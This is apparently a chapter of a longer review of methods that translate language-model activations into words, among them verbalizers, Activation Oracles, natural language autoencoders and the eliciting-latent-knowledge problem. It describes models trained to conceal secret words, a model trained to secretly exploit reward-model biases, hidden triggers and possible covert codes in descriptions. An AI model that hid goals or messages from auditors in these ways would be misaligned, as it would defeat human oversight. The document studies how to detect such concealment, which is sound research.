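LIT never sees the text, so it must get information from the activations. That information could be the text itself, which would be enough to answer the questions. Another model, trained to reconstruct the input from the activations, did so almost word for word when it had the activations for the whole input. An ordinary model that answered from these reconstructions also averaged 0.64.

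This suggests that a verbalizer could pass the test without reading anything the target had added to its input, but it doesn't prove that LIT works by recovering the text. With Llama, LIT beat the text-only baseline on the two questions about athletes, although the text-only model was at a disadvantage because its answers tend to be wordy and only the first 20 word-pieces counted.

### Facts about invented people

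Li and colleagues therefore built PersonaQA, the test that includes Gravos Brixuna. It has 72 invented people with six attributes each, and the target learned about each person from 500 short texts. There are three versions:

- In the original version, the attributes suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, people have one another's attributes. Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
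- In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are all new, as with Gravos Brixuna of Veloria.

The target then read only "My name is" and the person's name, and the verbalizer had to supply each attribute. The table gives the percentage of right answers with Llama:

| Attribute | Original, text only | Original, LIT | Shuffled, text only | Shuffled, LIT | Shuffled, Patchscopes | Fantasy, all methods |
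|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 36 | 72 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Food | 13 | 19 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Drink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Music | 9 | 33 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Sport | 22 | 29 | 3 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| Board game | 11 | 42 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 0 |

LIT scores well on the original version, but a model with no information about Mohammad Aziz can still guess Pakistan from his name. Shuffling removes that advantage, and LIT's scores fall sharply. Patchscopes seems to do better on sports and board games because it gets many attempts and there are few popular answers. A text-only model given equally many attempts got 19% right in both categories.

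In the shuffled version, a verbalizer lacks only the facts, since it already has the words "France" and "skiing". In the fantasy version, it also lacks the words "Veloria" and "Zephyrball", so the zeros there could mean that it can't find the fact or can't produce an unfamiliar name. The shuffled results are more informative because the verbalizer failed even when it had every word it needed.

In the shuffled version, LIT's answers matched the country the target had learned 3% of the time and the country in the original version 94% of the time. LIT was guessing from the names, so if the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz is from France, LIT would almost certainly have answered Pakistan.

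The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, since it correctly completed prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. But those facts are stored in its weights, and a model may not recall everything it knows about a person as soon as it reads the name. The prompt "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require the target to recall a country. The researchers also used only the first 15 of the model's 32 layers. If "Veloria" appears in the activations only when the target is about to name a country, no verbalizer could have found it in the activations they used. This would still be a serious limitation for an auditor, who would have to know which facts to make the target recall before she could read them.

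Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that timing matters. The target read a description of a person that ended with "Their name is", and the verbalizer had learned different facts about the same people. From the last two of the target's layers that they tested, the verbalizer got part of the name right 14% of the time, but never the full name. They think the verbalizer was finishing the target's sentence, which it could do because the two models share most of their weights.

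### Teaching the verbalizer the same facts

If a verbalizer fails because it lacks the target's knowledge, one remedy is to teach it that knowledge. Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy version with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained the target on everyone and the verbalizer on only some of the people, and tested the verbalizer on the others. They then ran the retrained verbalizer on an ordinary Llama that had never seen any of the biographies. Averaged over the six attributes, the accuracies were:

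| Method | Target had learned the facts | Target had not |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 24% | 27% |
| Patchscopes | 35% | 37% |
| Probe | 25% | not tested |

Both methods scored slightly higher in the second column than in the first. A verbalizer that translated activations faithfully should score zero in the second column, because the ordinary Llama has no facts about these people to translate. The first column's scores therefore don't by themselves show progress, even though the earlier scores were all zero.

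Li and colleagues take this as a sign that verbalizers draw on their own knowledge. That seems right, but the first column needs a slightly different explanation. The verbalizer had never read about the people it was tested on, so it couldn't remember that one of them came from Veloria. But training had taught it the short list of possible countries, foods and games, and with ten words to choose from, it would sometimes guess right.

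The probe was meant to show whether the activations contained the facts at all. Its accuracy ranged from 18% for countries (7 of 40 test people) to 38% for foods (15 of 40). With ten equally common answers, guessing would get about 10% right, or 4 of 40. It would get 7 or more right about one time in ten, but almost never 15. So if the answers were equally common, the probe did find something about foods. But if three in ten people shared a favourite food, always naming that food would score 30%, and the comparison includes no such baseline.

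The result for countries is even weaker evidence. In this larger version, the target gave the right country only 20% of the time when prompted directly, so there was little knowledge to read. The probe also had just 160 training examples, each a list of 4,096 numbers, and could easily have missed an existing pattern. So we can't tell from this result whether the verbalizers missed the facts or those activations didn't contain them.

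### What Activation Oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They report that their verbalizers, which they call Activation Oracles, can recover facts that are in the target's weights but not in its input. Activation Oracles are trained on LatentQA, as LIT is, and on a much larger number of other checkable questions. The researchers trained them only on activations from the original model, then used them on copies that had learned new facts.

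Both papers appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and both use PersonaQA, but the experiments differ in almost every detail:

| | Li and colleagues (LIT) | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of PersonaQA | original, shuffled, fantasy | shuffled only, rebuilt |
| Invented people | 72, later 200 | 100 |
| Targets | Llama 8B, Ministral 8B | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
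| Layers | average over the first 15 | halfway through the model |
| Baseline | text only | untrained copy, narrower training |
| Accuracy on shuffled facts | 0% to 8%, depending on attribute | about 14%; 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 |

With the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the amount of training data made no clear difference.

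The baselines don't rule out guessing. An untrained copy may do badly because it hasn't learned how to answer, and training might help mainly by teaching it to give short, plausible answers. Shuffling breaks the link between names and attributes but doesn't change how common each attribute is. If 20 of the 100 people like football, an oracle that always answers "football" gets 20% of the sports questions right without using the activations. Running the oracle on activations from a model that had never been trained on these people would have tested this. The 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 is harder to explain by guessing, since many attributes were shared by only three to five people.

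Their test with secret words is more convincing. They used 20 copies of Gemma, each trained to give hints about a word such as "gold" or "moon" without ever saying it. The researchers gave every copy the same prompt, which demanded the word and contained no hints. They then gave the oracle the copy's activations for the whole prompt and asked it what the secret word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Guessing from the whole English vocabulary would succeed far less often, so the oracle must have read something that wasn't in the text.

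This test is also easier than PersonaQA in one important way, because playing a guessing game gives a model a reason to keep the secret word active, whereas reading "My name is Maria Silva" gives it no reason to activate anything about board games. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the facts in their PersonaQA models were fragile. The models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where random guessing would score 50%.

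The two papers conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Li and colleagues show that verbalizers tend to fall back on their own knowledge and that the usual tests don't reveal it, but Karvonen and colleagues show that a more broadly trained verbalizer can sometimes report a fact that only the target has. Karvonen and colleagues didn't use the fantasy version, so their paper doesn't show that an oracle could produce a word like "Veloria". An auditor also needs more than occasional success, because at 14% accuracy about six in seven answers are wrong, and the oracles usually give an answer even when they have little evidence.

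### Later tests of Activation Oracles

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tests the published oracles on tasks where recovering the nearby text wouldn't help. In one, Qwen3 32B worked on maths problems, some of which left out necessary information. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both complete and incomplete problems. An oracle that read the activations should often have answered differently for the two kinds of problem, even though the words were the same. The tested oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of the 54 cases.

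They also asked an oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about topics that are censored in China, and it answered yes. But the oracle is a retrained copy of Qwen, so it could answer from its own knowledge of those topics. Without any activations, it sometimes revealed more of the censored information than it did with them. Its training had apparently weakened its own censorship, and its answers came from its own knowledge.

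The oracle did better in a test where the researchers steered Qwen towards talking like a pirate, but so slightly that the text hardly changed. A language model that read the text didn't detect the shift, but the oracle did. The oracle can therefore detect at least some differences that aren't visible in the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the answers. Qwen's oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle's accuracy was only 50%. But its AUC was 83%, meaning that 83% of the time it leaned more strongly towards "yes" in a case where "yes" was right than in one where "no" was right. Guessing would give 50% on either measure. The 53 identical answers might similarly hide small differences in how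 far the oracle leaned. But scoring can't explain all the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues used the AUC for their own test of flattery and still got only 60%, though with just 20 prompts.

Bauer and colleagues improved the training, mainly by using better questions. They split a model's reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked about something in the second part that the first part's text didn't reveal. Their oracles gave more specific answers and hallucinated less, but still often. Repeating a question helps filter out these errors. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only about a fifth of the cases remained.

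However, agreement across repeated answers doesn't show where they came from. If a verbalizer bases its answer on the name Mohammad Aziz, it may well answer "Pakistan" ten times out of ten. Repetition can filter out random fabrications, but not answers that consistently come from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

One might expect an oracle to do better if it trains on activations from the very model it has to read. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B to hint at secret words such as "leaf", and then trained oracles on these copies. In the setting with the clearest effect, the results were:

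| Oracle trained on | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| the original model | 94% |
| a model with a different secret word | 71% |
| a model with the same secret word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so the information had reached it, but the oracle had learned not to report it. This is probably because the word was present in all of its training examples and was hardly ever the right answer to a question. An interpreter can therefore leave out information it has, as well as add its own beliefs to a report. When an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that's weak evidence that the target doesn't have it.

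### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, described a general form of this problem and named it eliciting latent knowledge. ARC imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and learns to predict what the security camera will show after each action it could take. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. A person watching the screen thinks the diamond is safe. The AI may know it is gone, because it had to model the theft to predict the picture.

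The owners want to train a reporter, a network that reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people have supplied the answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two reporters that might result. A direct translator reports what the AI internally represents. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence, here the camera picture.

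Let $T(z,q)$ be the translator's answer to question $q$ when the AI's activations are $z$, let $S(z,q)$ be the simulator's answer, and let $y$ be the answer that people gave. In the cases where people were right, and the AI knew it,

$$T(z,q) = S(z,q) = y,$$

so training can't distinguish the two reporters. In a case where the camera fooled people,

$$S(z,q) = y \neq T(z,q),$$

and training penalises the translator for telling the truth. If the owners remove every doubtful case from the training data, the two reporters tie. If they leave in even a few mistakes, the simulator wins. As with the taxed sheep, more examples of the same kind can't break the tie.

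When both reporters score equally well in training, which one results depends on which is easier to learn. ARC worried that translation would get harder as AI systems improve, because a translator has to connect the AI's concepts to human ones and those concepts may become more complicated or less familiar, while a person stays about as hard to simulate. ARC considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, but for each it could describe a situation where training would still produce the simulator. In 2022 it paid $274,000 in prizes for proposals, but the worst-case problem remained open.

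Verbalizers such as LIT face a closely related ambiguity. The target and the verbalizer start as copies of one model, so they have the same knowledge of the world. During training, reporting the target's knowledge of New Zealand nearly always gives the same answer as recognising New Zealand and reporting the verbalizer's own knowledge of it. The shuffled people in PersonaQA separate the two strategies, and LIT was using the second. Unlike ARC's simulator, which could read the truth from the AI's activations but reports a human's mistake, LIT may have answered from its own knowledge without ever finding the target's fact.

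ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and ordinary cases may be easier. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer correctly for "Alice". They trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than those used in training. So a probe trained where people know the answers can sometimes still track the truth when the model's output is false. But the researchers had introduced the mistakes themselves, and everyone involved already had the relevant concepts. A diamond is also a familiar concept. If the AI's knowledge involved a concept that people lack, nobody could write the training question.

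Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that this affects evaluation as well as training, because any experiment that labels a description as true or false of an activation must either solve ARC's problem or assume it away. He distinguishes truths about the input text, truths determined by the activation, and truths about the model's whole computation, such as what it is planning. Researchers can check only the first kind without access to what the model knows, and an overseer needs that kind least. PersonaQA partly avoids this problem by putting known facts into the target, but the fantasy results show that a fact in the weights may be missing from the activation the researchers chose to read.

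### Finding where an answer came from

Several controls can help to locate the source of a verbalizer's answer. Each one rules out a different explanation:

| Control | What the researcher does | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | asks a model that has the input text but no activations | the text was enough |
| Facts only the target has | trains new facts into the target and keeps them from the verbalizer | the verbalizer already knew the answer |
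| Facts only the verbalizer has | uses a target that lacks facts the verbalizer knows | the verbalizer adds its own knowledge |
| Swapped activations | replaces the activations with ones from another input or another target | the verbalizer ignores the activations |

A text-only baseline takes careful work, because a model that fails to answer from the text may just have been asked a badly worded question. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of identifying the native language of people who wrote essays in English. Before counting the native language as hidden knowledge, the researchers gave Qwen3 8B the essay and asked for the answer in 32 different wordings.

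Swapping works well when a second model interprets the raw output of another method, because that model might fill in a sensible answer of its own. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), DeepSeek V3 worked on questions while producing only filler, such as rows of dots. The researchers decoded lists of likely words from its activations over the dots, and another model tried to pick out the answer from each list. On one task, its first choice was right 74.6% of the time, but only 0.6% of the time when the researchers gave it the list from a different question. The second model was clearly using the lists rather than its own general knowledge.

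However, activations from a different input may simply reveal a different text. To show that a verbalizer reads what the target has added, researchers should keep the text the same and change only the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test with three models that had each learned to conceal a different word. All three received the same message, but the same verbalizer gave a different answer for each, so the differences couldn't have come from the text.

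The same design would work well for PersonaQA. Researchers could train one copy of the target on the claim that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and another on the claim that he comes from China. If a verbalizer answered "France" for one and "China" for the other, neither his name nor the verbalizer's own knowledge could explain the difference. To also test whether the verbalizer can report a country it has no word for, they could use Veloria and another invented country instead. They should take the activations at a point where the target is about to use the fact, and check with a good probe that the activations contain it.

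A verbalizer's answer can also come from the question. Li and colleagues gave LIT the activations for a sentence about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin and asked for the official currency, adding that it must be the shekel. LIT answered that it was. When they suggested the forint more tentatively, LIT gave the correct answer, the New Zealand dollar. An auditor who asks about deception because she suspects it may therefore get an answer that repeats her suspicion. She should ask neutral questions, and also suggest the opposite to see whether the verbalizer confirms that too.

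*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two models. One writes down what it can recover from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model then answers questions from that text alone. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the best verbalizer that answers questions directly. A person can also read the text to check whether it supports an answer. But the first model is trained to reconstruct the target's *input*. Given the activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna", a perfect version would write exactly that sentence and not mention Veloria.

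Two of the controls work even when nobody knows the right answer, which matters for concepts that people don't have. Suppose a verbalizer gives a strange but specific description of an activation. The description probably depends on something in the target if a text-only model never produces it and it disappears when a researcher swaps in activations from another target that has read the same text. It might still describe that thing poorly.

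These controls would have caught Kircher's error. Someone could have given him a different pharaoh's cartouche and checked whether he again read it as being about Osiris and the Nile. The algebraic reading of the Babylonian tablets would have passed, because it changed from problem to problem, gave the right numbers, and couldn't have been produced by someone who hadn't seen the tablets. But it used one concept where the scribes had two. Høyrup found this by asking why the scribes never interchanged two words that every translation treated as the same.

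## How much a description in words can carry

A verbalizer's description can depend on the target and still lose most of what the target represents. The loss can happen when the verbalizer tries to recognise what an activation contains and put it into words, or when a person tries to understand those words.

Verbalizers usually start as copies of the target, so they begin with all of its concepts, but they may still fail to convey them. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3 8B to describe the original model's activations. In one test, a probe answered a yes-or-no question about a text's language correctly 99.5% of the time. GPT-5, answering from the verbalizer's descriptions, was right 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen can read many languages, so the verbalizer didn't lack the concept. But it had been trained to describe only English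 text, and when Chalnev added other languages to its training, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 78.5%.

### Lenses that name single word-pieces

The simplest way to turn an activation into words uses the target's own last step. A language model normally multiplies its final activation by a matrix $W$, which has one row for every word-piece in its vocabulary, and gets a score for each possible next word-piece. The logit lens does the same with an activation $h$ from an earlier layer:

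$$s = W h.$$

The highest-scoring word-pieces are a rough guide to what the activation represents, but they can be a poor one in early layers, where activations haven't yet taken the form that $W$ normally receives. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from 2026, tries to correct for this by first multiplying the activation by another matrix, which estimates how a change at that layer would affect what the model goes on to write. Anthropic's researchers used it to find words that a model seems to be reasoning with but that are neither copied from its input nor predictions of the next word. The lens may not suit every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next word-piece at all 11 layers of that small, old model, though the lens is meant for more than recovering the next word-piece.

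Both lenses can only rank word-pieces already in the model's vocabulary. "Veloria" is unlikely to be one of them, so a lens might return a fragment like "Vel". "Confirmation bias" takes two words, and a list that includes "bias" and "confirm" would also fit several other ideas. However, a large vocabulary can include entries for some ideas that English has no single word for. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which replicated the main claims about the Jacobian lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, also gives preliminary evidence that Chinese characters for "what does this mean" become active when the model processes an ambiguous sentence.

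*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to phrases. It computes a direction from the text of a candidate phrase and checks how well it fits the activation. This could identify "confirmation bias", but something has to propose the phrase first, and the candidates won't include a concept that nobody has named.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A longer description could define a concept that no word-piece names. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, learns to write such descriptions without anyone telling it what an activation means. It has two modules, both made from copies of the target, and each training step goes like this:

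1. The target reads a text, and the researchers save one activation $h$, usually from about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. The first module, the verbalizer, receives $h$ in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second module, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and tries to produce the original activation.
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between the two activations. They train the reconstructor to reduce it, and they use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to a small distance.

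The two modules therefore share one goal, which is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Chalnev's verbalizer, which he developed independently, learns in nearly the same way.

Training fails if the verbalizer starts as an unmodified copy of the target, because the copy has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked it to summarize the four or five features that a language model would be processing at the end of each snippet. They first trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries.

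The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. After practice on the summaries it was around 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

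### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every description could omit a rare concept that people lack, and the FVE would barely change. Suppose a concept is active in one activation in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance there. If the verbalizer never mentioned it, the overall FVE would fall by only about 0.00001. An FVE of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the descriptions cover 80% of the target's concepts.

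Chalnev found that the verbalizer omitted something more ordinary, the answer to an arithmetic problem. He gave Qwen unfinished problems such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, a probe could read the first digit from the activation every time, but the verbalizer never gave the whole answer. It mostly wrote common numbers such as 5, 10 and 12, whatever the problem was.

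*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests three reasons why some information never reaches the text. The information may be absent from the activation, which could be why descriptions didn't get better at revealing a blogger's age after early training. It may be present but contribute little to the reconstruction, which could be why descriptions revealed less about a book's historical period as training went on, even while the reconstruction improved. Or the verbalizer may need more training, since its ability to reveal secret words kept improving for most of the run. More of the same training would help only in the last case.

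The choice of layer matters too. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed biases in the reward models that score AI answers, and then taught it to exploit those biases secretly. Descriptions from an NLA at a layer just before the model's midpoint covered reward-model bias and sometimes named the study. Descriptions from an NLA at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. Anthropic reports that automated auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found this hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This is a success, but the verbalizer was a copy of the trained model, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge of the study.

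Descriptions can also reveal something new more readily if researchers remove what the target model shares with an ordinary one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of copies trained to conceal a word. Verbalizing the differences recovered the concealed word for most of the copies. The concealed words were ordinary ones, so they were already in the verbalizer's vocabulary.

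Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information can't be verbalized at all. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

### Why the text stays readable

The loss doesn't require $z$ to be English. The verbalizer could write "marmalade" for every legal text, and if the reconstructor learned this, both would do well. In some early runs without training on summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE went up.

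The practice prevents this at the start, and a penalty helps prevent it later. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had straight after practice. If the verbalizer now always writes a coined word in a place where it would originally have written it once in a million times, the penalty for that word is about $\ln 10^6 \approx 14$. A word that it would nearly always have written there adds almost nothing. A new word would have to improve the reconstruction a lot to outweigh this penalty. So the penalty that keeps the descriptions readable also makes the verbalizer less likely to coin a term for a concept that has none.

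To test whether the exact wording carried a secret message, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests it didn't. Denamganaï found much the same with a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. Having another model reword a description typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the one produced from an unrelated description, while shuffling the words moved it 15%.

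However, these tests can't rule out every kind of code. Denamganaï's rewording model had the same pretraining as the NLA, so a word might have a meaning for both of them that it doesn't have for people. Its rewording could preserve that meaning, and a human reader would still miss it.

### Descriptions that are useful and mostly false

Readable descriptions can still be wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a text that gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that someone's real name was coming, but a single sentence gave three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

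Lek and colleagues asked a language model to answer questions about a text, such as its topic or tense, from the NLA's description alone. They also counted the claims in each description that the text contradicted or didn't support. These are the results for four NLAs that Anthropic released:

| Target | Questions answered correctly | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 93% |
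| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 76% |

When they trained NLAs themselves, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. Both results are evidence against the idea that better reconstruction will make the descriptions more accurate.

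A mostly false description can still let the reconstructor recover an activation, because it needs only enough clues to identify the right one. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this by having Claude write false summaries for the practice stage. One summary traced a Latin American textile craft to Portuguese fishing villages. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of an ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The NLA may have relied on the few accurate parts, since even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that part of a description contributes most to the reconstruction.

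In a milder test, Claude expressed a love of ancient Carthage in every summary. Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of this within 200 steps, presumably because praising Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor. So training removes irrelevant statements but can keep false ones related to the text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that the text has enough information to identify an activation, but not that the text is a true account of what the activation does. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

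Denamganaï's experiment fits this argument. He tested which of two descriptions the reconstructor turned into an activation closer to the real one. The right description came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when he changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", the original came closer than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance with 35 conversations. He had to assume that the original claim was true. Since most of the claims that Lek and colleagues checked for the same target had no support, he may often have been comparing one false claim with another. Even so, the change hardly affected the reconstructor's output, and training can't reward accuracy that doesn't affect that output.

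Lek and colleagues, however, compare claims with the text, so anything the target has added will look unsupported. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the message had given any plausible reason to, and a fact-checker with only the text would have marked this as an error. The researchers later found the likely cause in the training data, where someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, so the claim about Russian was probably the most informative one in the description.

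Rewarding descriptions for claims that the text supports could therefore remove the information an auditor needs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that using such a reward briefly at the end of training increased accuracy without much loss on most other tests, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague. This reward does not count claims that nobody can check against the text. Descriptions can therefore still include some claims about the model's own thinking, but the reward gives no reason to trust them.

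Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction instead. Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west, each equally often, and the verbalizer can communicate only that it points east or west. That is useful information, but the reconstructor must give a single answer. For activations of length 1, the smallest expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the remaining possibilities. East and west cancel out, so $\mu = 0$ and the error is 2, just as it was with all four directions. The verbalizer gets no reward for having ruled out two of them. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description, so it can reward this kind of partial information. On three models, the descriptions were about as useful as before, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%. That is a clear improvement,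 but most of the claims still had no support.

### Changing the description to change the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description names something the target uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and Claude ended the next line with "rabbit". They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one, and steered Claude with the difference.

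With strong enough steering, Claude stopped writing "rabbit". About half the time, it used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme, as intended. In other cases, the line became incoherent.

Another test addressed the possibility that the steering had simply made the word "mouse" more likely. Claude was asked for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, then steered Claude with the edit. Claude gave odd numbers more often, although the edit mentioned neither "odd" nor any particular number. The researchers take this as evidence that the description had captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may just be responding as it would to a new instruction.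 Šekrst and Geld's reading seems safer, particularly because the researchers couldn't reproduce the result through Claude's public interface.

Either way, the test shows that words can carry information into the target as well as out of it. But the researchers could make these edits only because they knew what "rabbit" and "reward" meant. If a description contained a term they didn't understand, they wouldn't know what to change it to.

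### The case for new words

The reconstructor is a poor stand-in for a human reader because it is made from the target and starts with the target's concepts. A hint that is enough for the reconstructor may mean nothing to a person. An NLA could in principle get a perfect score on a concept that people lack, even if its description confused every human reader.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for concepts their vocabulary lacks. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so that even a machine's notion of sentiment or good code won't quite match ours. If researchers call a feature "sentiment", they will tend to assume it works like human sentiment. An unfamiliar name, like the untranslated Egyptian word "maat", would remind them that they still have to find out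 how the feature works. A word is also easier to reuse than a paragraph, and people can combine it with other words, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer several objections. One is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They reply that machines that surpass people will probably widen it, since people don't yet know how to do what those machines do. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the evidence that models converge on a shared structure is too coarse to settle the matter. Others hope to map every feature and circuit in a model. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped all the connections in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand how it works.

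The most serious objection is that we can always write a longer description using existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be possible for any concept. That makes their title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary", too strong, because if a long description exists, a new word is useful but not necessary, though chunking can make it very valuable. But they may also concede too much, because no description can convey a distinction the interpreter lacks, and a new word for it could serve only as a placeholder.

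### Teaching a model a new word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to create such words for a model. A language model first turns each word-piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word such as "single". They then collected 2,100 training examples. Each paired a request ending with "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word, with an answer that had a particular property, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted the new word's embedding to make these answers more likely than Gemma's usual ones. Nothing else in the model changed, so Gemma behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

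To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples the word closed:

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{usual}}}{x_{\text{examples}} - x_{\text{usual}}}.$$

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples averaged 1.2. A word that brought Gemma's average down to 2 would close 98% of the gap.

They also asked Gemma what the new word meant, although its training had included no definitions. They checked each reply by replacing the new word in the request with Gemma's synonym or description and measuring the gap again, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

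| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

A single existing word usually loses most of the effect, while a paragraph keeps nearly all of it. This supports Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's view that our present words are too coarse, but it more strongly supports the objection that longer descriptions can compensate.

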